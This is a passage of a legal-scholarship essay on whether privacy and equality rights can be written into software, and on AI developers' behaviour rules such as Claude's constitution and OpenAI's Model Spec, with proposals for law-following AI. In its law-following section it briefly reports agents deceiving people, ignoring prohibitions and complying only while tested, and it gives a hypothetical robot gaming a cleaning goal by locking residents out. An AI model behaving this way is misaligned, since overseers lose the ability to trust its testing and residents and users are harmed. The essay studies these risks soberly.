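Discrimination law concerns equality rights, but it is a useful comparison because computer scientists have proposed many metrics for it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, compared these metrics with the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union and found that none reliably captured it. They call the court's approach "contextual equality" because judges decide case by case whom to compare, what counts as a disadvantage and how large it must be.

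The court usually describes an unlawful disparity in phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more". It has occasionally accepted figures. Discrimination looked likely where women made up 80%, 87% or 89% of those affected, and an Advocate General thought 60% would probably be too low. These figures don't set a fixed threshold. If a developer programmed a warning at 80%, it would never flag a rule where women made up 75% of those affected year after year, although the court may accept a smaller disparity as evidence of discrimination if it persists over a long period.

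Courts also differ in whom they compare. A German foundation limited a scholarship to people who had passed the first German state examination in law. The Court of Justice saw no evidence that this put any particular ethnic group at a disadvantage. A Swedish labour court, by contrast, accepted that a requirement to speak Swedish could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, though it found the requirement justified.

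Metrics are still useful, and Wachter and colleagues propose their own, conditional demographic disparity, as standard evidence. It shows whether a group makes up a larger share of the rejected than of the accepted among otherwise comparable people, such as applicants with the same qualification. A judge would then decide whether the comparison was appropriate and the disparity justified. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that the court's reasoning and the metrics both rest on value judgments that are often unstated.

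Privacy and fairness differ partly in subject matter. A definition of singling out describes what an attacker can learn and need not settle whether anyone had a good reason for publishing the data, whereas a finding of discrimination depends on comparisons and justifications. But much of informational self-determination resembles discrimination law in this respect. It is no easier to write a formula for whether a witness counts as "involved" in a case, or whether a new use of data is compatible with the old one, than for "considerably more". Even identifiability varies with context, since a common surname may identify a pupil in a classroom but not a citizen in a country.

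### Can anyone check it before use?

A mathematical property can sometimes be proved, which is better than testing it. Even 10,000 successful queries could not show that the wiretap engine would never fail. A proof that an algorithm is differentially private covers every possible dataset and every attack on the results, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Somebody must still check separately that the programmers implemented the algorithm correctly.

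A proof also holds only under its assumptions. Cohen and Nissim assume that the people in the data are a random sample and that the attacker knows nothing beyond the published results. These assumptions do not weaken their case against k-anonymity, because a technique that fails against a poorly informed attacker will not stop a well-informed one. They matter much more for a technique that passes, because real attackers can consult social networks and old newspapers.

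Checking each system separately is not enough either. Cohen and Nissim construct two programs that are each safe under their definition. One extracts a secret key from part of the data and publishes it. The other uses the same key to encrypt one person's record and publishes the result. Anyone with both outputs can read the record, so an authority that examined the programs one at a time would approve a combination that reveals it. Differential privacy handles combinations better because the values of ε add up, so two releases at 0.1 give a total of at most 0.2. But someone must keep track of all releases from the same data, including later ones by other departments.

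Deletion is harder to verify from outside. Garg and colleagues note that a company cannot in general prove to a user that it has deleted her data, because it could have kept a secret copy. They therefore assume an honest company that wants to know whether its own procedures work. An inspector can search for copies, but that would examine the company's conduct rather than the system's design.

A correct finding about whether a rule discriminates can become outdated. A rule that burdens part-time workers may affect mostly women when it is introduced, but women may make up a smaller share of those affected later if more men work part-time. The Court of Justice accepts that judges may look at different points in time. A developer who measured a disparity before release would have to measure it again.

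These difficulties make advance checks incomplete, but the checks are still useful. They are most reliable at finding failures, because one successful attack or one forbidden record in the results shows that a system lacks the property.

### Is having the property enough?

Poscher's threshold of everyday risk is the best reason to think that a right can sometimes serve as a specification, because developers can keep a system below it. His example is the German coronavirus warning app, which avoided central storage of personal data and therefore posed almost no risk of abuse. Truly anonymous statistics are a similar case, since the GDPR does not apply to them.

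For most systems that the state runs on personal data, however, German constitutional law requires three further things that code cannot supply. The first is a statute, which the Bavarian police at first lacked for VeRA, according to GFF. Parliament later created the missing power, which changed the legal position without any change to the software.

The second is a threshold for interference in the individual case. The facts that justify a deep search concern a gang or a bomb on a particular day. Testing the software before delivery cannot establish these facts, and the software cannot verify them later.

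The third is a remedy. Logs help a court reconstruct a search, but the person concerned also needs an authority that tells her about it where it can, and a judge who can declare the search unlawful and order the police to delete the results.

A supporter of the proposal could widen the specification to include a valid statute, trained officers, and an independent court. The premise would then be nearly true, but the specification would describe an institution, and a software company cannot deliver a statute or a court with its product.

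Private companies do not need a statute for each use of data, so the premise is somewhat more plausible for them. But a company's power affects the balance, so a scoring program that is acceptable in a small online shop may be unlawful, even if unchanged, when a dominant platform uses it to decide who can communicate with the public.

### May developers make the remaining choices?

Someone has to choose ε, a definition of deletion, and a rule for unlabelled police records. Parliament cannot settle every detail of this kind, and engineers understand the consequences better than most politicians. The German judgment on police data allows a similar division of labour for technical details.

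A choice that looks technical, such as raising ε from 0.1 to 5 in a configuration file, can decide how much protection people get. Wachter and colleagues warn that developers who hard-code a fairness metric take over a decision that belongs to the courts, and that anyone who wants to discriminate can pick the metric that makes the system look best. Orwat and colleagues made a similar criticism of the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which spread value judgments among many actors, most of them unelected. The judgments they list include how to interpret a right, how to measure and add up risks, how to resolve conflicts between values and what level of risk to accept.

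Developers can reply that they would follow an official number if one existed. This is fair, and it puts the responsibility on parliaments and supervisory authorities. Until they act, a developer can at least publish the number it chose and its reasons, and make the number easy to change. These steps do not make the choice legitimate, but they let a court or parliament correct it.

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, in *Legal Protection by Design*, raises a deeper objection about code's power to enforce a choice once someone has made it. Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, describes how the EU increasingly requires developers to implement legal requirements in their software. Hildebrandt distinguishes two ways of doing this. In "legal by design", a programmer translates a norm into code that enforces itself, so the programmer's reading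 becomes the norm, its execution and the verdict. In "legal protection by design", developers build systems whose actions people can still examine and dispute. Outsiders must be able to test these systems, for example by reading the source code, and the default settings must contain checks and balances.

Suppose a welfare office stops payments to anyone who has moved out of the city. The first version of its software stops payments without warning as soon as a claimant's registered address changes, and no official can restart them. A woman who has registered at her sister's address outside the city while her flat is being repaired receives no money. The second version shows her which entry triggered the rule, continues the payments while an official considers her objection, and lets the official decide that she has not moved. Both versions contain the same rule, but only the second allows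 anyone to argue about what "moved out" means.

Hildebrandt regards "legal by design" as a contradiction in terms, because a law that nobody can disobey is discipline or administration rather than law. This goes too far if it counts against every technical barrier. A lock on wiretap data, for example, protects citizens precisely because police officers cannot disobey it. Her stronger, practical point is that norms need interpretation and a programmer may misinterpret them. The danger is greatest when code restricts the person whom the right is supposed to protect. But even a lock on the police requires some way to dispute it, since a harmless burglary report may be mislabeled and a tapped call may not be labeled at all.

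Developers may therefore make many of the remaining choices provisionally, as long as others can find, test and overrule them. The original premise would make the developer's decision final.

### Excluding designs and setting conditions

A complete specification of a right would guarantee that any system built to it respected the right. Informational self-determination cannot provide that guarantee, at least against the state, but it can provide necessary conditions that rule out some designs. If Cohen and Nissim are right about singling out, a hospital may not treat patient records as anonymous merely because they are k-anonymous. A border authority may not screen passengers with software that rewrites its own criteria without review, even if the software finds many smugglers. In such cases, a developer can reject a design before spending money on it and without weighing competing interests.

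Rights set conditions for other designs. A police platform may search case files if a statute limits the data and methods, the facts of the case reach the required threshold, and a court can later examine what happened. The developer can build the labels, locks and logs that make these conditions enforceable, but parliament, the police and the courts remain responsible for the rest. A supplier can therefore truthfully tell a police force that its platform can be used lawfully, but not that every use will be lawful.

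## Rights in the rules that govern AI models' behaviour

A police analysis platform has a limited range of functions, so its supplier can check it against a list of conditions before selling it. A general-purpose language model has too many possible uses to list in advance, from writing poems to searching a company's emails. Its developer therefore writes rules for the model's behaviour and trains the model to follow them. Anthropic, the US company behind the model Claude, calls its rules a constitution. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described his company's draft rules as a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

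### A company's constitution and a country's

Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, as a list of principles drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. During training, the model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles. One principle was to choose the response most respectful of everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights, among other things. Such a principle ranks answers but sets no minimum standard, so if every available answer invades someone's privacy, the model satisfies it by choosing the least invasive one.

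The current version, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), mostly explains the character and judgement the company wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic warns that the legal sense of the word "constitution" can mislead. The table compares the document with the Basic Law.

| | Basic Law | Claude's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote it | Delegates chosen by the state parliaments | Anthropic |
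| Who can change it | Two-thirds majorities in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat | Anthropic |
| What nobody may change | The principles in Articles 1 and 20, including human dignity | Nothing |
| What it governs | All German public authority | Claude models for general use, but not fully some specialised ones |
| Who enforces it | Courts, including on a complaint by the person affected | Anthropic, through training and testing |

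The last row matters most to the person affected. A driver whose number plate the police scan can go to a court the police do not control. A user whom Claude misleads can complain to Anthropic or sue under consumer or data protection law, but the judge would apply that law, not Claude's constitution.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI can also change the boundaries on its own. The principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions was at the highest level of the Spec until 29 October 2026, when OpenAI moved it to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, though it may make little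 practical difference. Side effects often affect people other than the user, and those people had no vote on the change.

### Negative rights as a minimum for all systems

A company can put any values it likes into a document that governs its AI models' behaviour. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes negative human rights as a common minimum for all civilian AI systems. These are liberty rights, such as the rights to life, property and freedom from torture.

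They leave out social rights, which they call positive rights, for practical reasons. It makes sense to demand that no AI system injure anyone, but not that every system provide health care, which is the state's job. States also agree more widely on negative rights. Even a government that violates its citizens' rights is unlikely to want machines to do so without its orders.

A duty not to interfere is also easier to state than a goal, because it can stay the same while the goals differ. Regulators can require both a house-cleaning robot and share-trading software to leave people unharmed without first agreeing on what a good life or a good portfolio is. A robot instructed only to clean might lock the residents out, because an empty house is easier to keep clean. Bajgar and Horenovsky thus treat rights as side constraints, in Nozick's sense, on whatever goal the system pursues.

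One proposal defers to judges instead of defining each right. A behaviour counts as respecting human rights if a designated system of courts or commissions would rule that it does. An AI system would learn to predict those rulings from court judgments, statutes, legal literature and human feedback. Before acting, it would estimate how likely its plan is to violate a right and how serious the violation would be. It would drop the plan if the risk exceeded a threshold and otherwise count the risk against the plan.

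### How large the penalty must be

For systems that learn by maximising a numerical reward, Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest a penalty for each violation of

*R*max / *p*,

where *R*max is the most reward the system can earn from its task. They describe *p* as the minimum probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula does not work that way. With *p* = 0.99, the penalty would be barely larger than the reward, and the system would still gain from a plan that had a 90% chance of violating someone's right. The formula makes sense if *p* is the highest risk of a violation that people will tolerate.

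Suppose the maximum reward is 100 and the tolerated risk is 0.1%. The penalty is then 100 / 0.001 = 100,000. A plan that earns the full reward with a 0.05% risk of a violation is worth

100 − (0.0005 × 100,000) = 50.

At a risk of 0.2%, the same plan would be worth −100, and the system would choose to do nothing. A risk-free plan worth only 80 would beat both, so the penalty also discourages risks below the threshold.

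The risk threshold cannot be zero, or the system would never act, since almost every action carries some risk. But a system that carried out a million plans, each with a 0.05% risk, would cause about 500 violations. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, as with the wiretap filter. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that Americans tolerate about 1.3 road deaths a year for every 10,000 registered vehicles, and they expect advanced AI could do far better in some uses.

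The scheme also needs a cap on the reward. Without one, the reward for a plan could be large enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. Habermas feared that policy goals would outweigh rights in the same way once judges weighed them against each other.

### Conflicts, omissions and unforeseen harm

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to find the address of a man who attacked her, because she wants a court order against him. Her security and his privacy conflict, and her story may be false. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that most human rights are qualified and think AI could learn to imitate how courts balance them. If the system is unsure, it should choose a plan that is clearly permissible, ask a human or refrain from acting. Refusing the woman's request protects the man, but it may leave her without protection if her story is true. A better-designed assistant would direct her to the court or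 the police, who can check her story and obtain the address lawfully.

Harm by omission is a larger gap. A cleaning robot that finds its owner unconscious and keeps vacuuming violates no negative right. Bajgar and Horenovsky reply that the constraints are only part of a safe system, which also needs good positive goals. That is fair, but someone has to choose those goals, which brings back the disagreement about values that they hoped to avoid. Inaction can also be dangerous, as when a self-driving car stops on a railway crossing, so they recommend it only where it is safe.

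A system can only avoid harm it foresees. Bajgar and Horenovsky concede that their proposal gives limited protection against harms that arise from many interactions across society, such as the wider effects of recommendation algorithms. They also leave open how to stop a capable system from influencing the judges whose verdicts it must predict. Among other things, they suggest letting later judges, with better tools, revise earlier verdicts.

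Bajgar and Horenovsky's definition is also weak where judges have not ruled. They asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, about an algorithm that leads users to conspiracy theories because believers click more predictably. The model's answer was that the plan violated freedom of thought. They offer this only as an illustration and acknowledge that such models were not reliable. But even a perfect predictor would have had little to predict, since courts have hardly ever applied that right. Case law is a much better guide to killing and theft, which criminal law already forbids, than to manipulation.

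### Law-following AI

Since 2025, legal scholars have developed a broader proposal that AI agents should obey the law in general, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in *Law-Following AI* (2025). An agent here is a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the argument that the law has always assumed human agents have their own duty to obey it, whatever their employer wants. An accountant who falsifies the books on the boss's orders is still liable. If software with no such duty does the accounts, the employer no longer has an accountant who might object. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want AI agents to refuse illegal orders.

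They give constitutional rights a central place when the state uses such agents. In high-stakes settings such as government, they want agents to comply rigorously with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A government that wants to violate rights on a large scale has so far needed many officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Agents trained only to obey would remove that obstacle. An agent that works for a company would get its duties mainly from ordinary legislation, because constitutional rights apply to companies mainly through such legislation.

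*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers a founder who staffs a company with AI agents and leaves them without human oversight. It is unclear who would be liable for the agents' actions, since they are not legal persons and the founder may not have known what they were doing. But their conduct would still comply with the law or break it, however lawyers classify them, so it makes sense to design them to comply.

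An agent faces a harder problem when a statute conflicts with the constitution. Suppose an officer had asked an agent working for the Hessian police to run a precautionary search in 2022. § 25a of the police act allowed the search, and the Federal Constitutional Court did not find the provision unconstitutional until February 2023. The agent would have taken part in an unjustified interference with constitutional rights if it obeyed the statute, but refusing would have meant setting aside an act of parliament on its own reading of the Basic Law. Ordinary German judges must refer such a question to the Constitutional Court. The agent should probably act as a conscientious official would, reporting its doubts and following the statute unless the violation is obvious. Law-following therefore protects constitutional rights best where courts have already clarified them.

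*The Law-Following AI Framework* finds the proposal legally workable but doubts that it is technically feasible. Experiments have shown capable agents deceiving people and ignoring prohibitions to reach their goals. An agent might therefore obey the law during testing and break it once supervision weakens, which the paper calls performative compliance.

### Privacy, manipulation and autonomy in the current documents

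Anthropic gives Claude a short list of hard constraints that no argument or instruction can override, such as never helping with a bioweapons attack. They are side constraints and do not require Claude to prevent such attacks, so it can always comply with all of them by refusing.

None of the hard constraints protects privacy or freedom of thought as such. Privacy, freedom from undue surveillance and autonomy are among the many considerations Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally respect their choice. The protection is firmer when a company that builds a product on Claude tries to turn it against the product's users. Claude should then refuse to collect users' data illegally or to manipulate them against their interests, for example through false urgency.

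Anthropic treats manipulation more strictly than privacy because it wants honesty to work almost like a hard constraint. Claude may influence people through evidence and sound arguments, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Anthropic regards it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This check resembles the question about hidden influence in Keese and Leiser's test for freedom of thought. It would flag the late-night messages to anxious voters more easily than sincere flattery, which Claude may be comfortable disclosing.

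OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets red lines against using the company's models for mass surveillance, for targeted or scaled manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. It also commits OpenAI to protecting people's privacy in their interactions with AI. Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in the October 2026 edition. They are firmly worded promises, but OpenAI decides what counts as mass surveillance. If a police force wanted to search two years of radio cell data, German law would require a statute and an identifiable danger, whereas whether the red line applied would depend on how OpenAI interpreted "mass surveillance".

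The rules for the model itself have several levels. Neither users nor developers can override root-level rules, and the new edition puts more emphasis on using these rules to stop the model from exposing private information or breaking the law. Support for human agency is a default, according to Newsroom America. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually want as the user's decision. This is close to a right to make up one's own mind, although a user can waive it.

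Microsoft published its draft code of conduct for AI models on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide models from 2027. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, adds that it bans certain actions and that the company wants feedback. The code's main theme is human control, and Revell says it aims to ensure that people keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans).

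Human control of AI models and individual liberty are different aims. An employer who tells a model to read the staff's private messages is exercising human control. The staff are protected only if the person in control respects their rights or another rule makes the model refuse.

### Can models recognise a violation?

Researchers have begun to test whether models can identify rights violations. *UDHRBench* (2026) put 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, a model from Qatar. Experts then judged whether each of the 4,496 answers was compatible with human rights. The experts' agreement was high, at 0.801 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

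The models seldom rejected a right openly. Their wrong answers typically cited efficiency, risk management or scientific neutrality. These can all be legitimate aims, but a legitimate aim satisfies only the first step of the proportionality test. A model that stops there would approve many measures that a court would strike down.

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) tests legal reasoning more directly, with tasks that human rights experts validated. Leading models achieved about 50% to 57% accuracy on the structured tasks, and their results varied considerably across repeated tests. Among the tasks with fixed answers, the models did worst at detecting that someone had violated an obligation, an ability that Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal depends on. The paper concludes that current models are not adequate for this kind of legal reasoning.

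The earlier paper *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) gave five models questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and used a language model to check their answers against the Universal Declaration. Models whose answers were less typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies were 2% to 4% more likely to give an answer that violated the Declaration. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand and found that the automated assessor was right about 91% of the time. Its error rate was larger than the difference between the models, so the comparison is reliable only if the assessor erred about equally often for each model.

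The human annotators also disagreed with each other. When one answer expressed reluctance to have drug addicts as neighbours, some annotators thought it violated human rights, while others saw it as a personal preference. Under the Basic Law, a private person's wish about neighbours would not be an interference, but a city that banned addicts from a district would have to justify the ban. Whether a statement violates a right can therefore depend on who acts on it, and a question without context doesn't specify who is acting.

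### Do models apply the rules consistently?

A model that recognises a clear violation may still apply a vague rule differently each time. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a panel of language models judged whether responses in 5,000 scenarios, drawn from real chatbot conversations, complied with constitution-style rules. The models interpreted the same rule differently. The researchers reduced the disagreement by rewriting ambiguous rules, as a legislature might, and by instructing the models how to interpret them, much as principles of statutory interpretation guide courts.

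The paper contains two versions of one rule. In one, a response "must respect" everyone's privacy, independence, reputation, family, property rights and rights of association. In the other, it must not infringe on them. The first could require a model to defend someone's reputation, while the second only forbids damaging it. The negative wording narrows the duty, as Bajgar and Horenovsky would want, but neither version specifies what to do when a true report damages a politician's reputation. Greater consistency among the judges also doesn't prove that they read the rule correctly, since they could all misread it in the same way.

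*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether models follow their own developers' documents. The researchers split the documents into more than 100 statements about behaviour, generated prompts to test each one, and had each developer's own models judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers, they found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A developer can't easily blame a failure on a rival's judge, but the judge may still have misunderstood the rule. A good score is weaker evidence than a failure, because a model and a judge from the same company may overlook the same problems.

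OpenAI does not claim full compliance either. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The 2025 experiments predate both that edition of the Model Spec and Claude's current constitution, so their figures cannot be applied to today's models.

Most of this evidence comes from written answers, and defending secret surveillance in writing does not put anyone under surveillance. A model that condemns it in an essay might still carry it out as one step of a long task. To test for this, researchers would have to give an agent access to realistic files and a task that is easiest to complete by violating someone's rights. For example, they could ask it to find out who leaked a document, place the staff's private messages within its reach, and check the logs to see whether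 it opened them.
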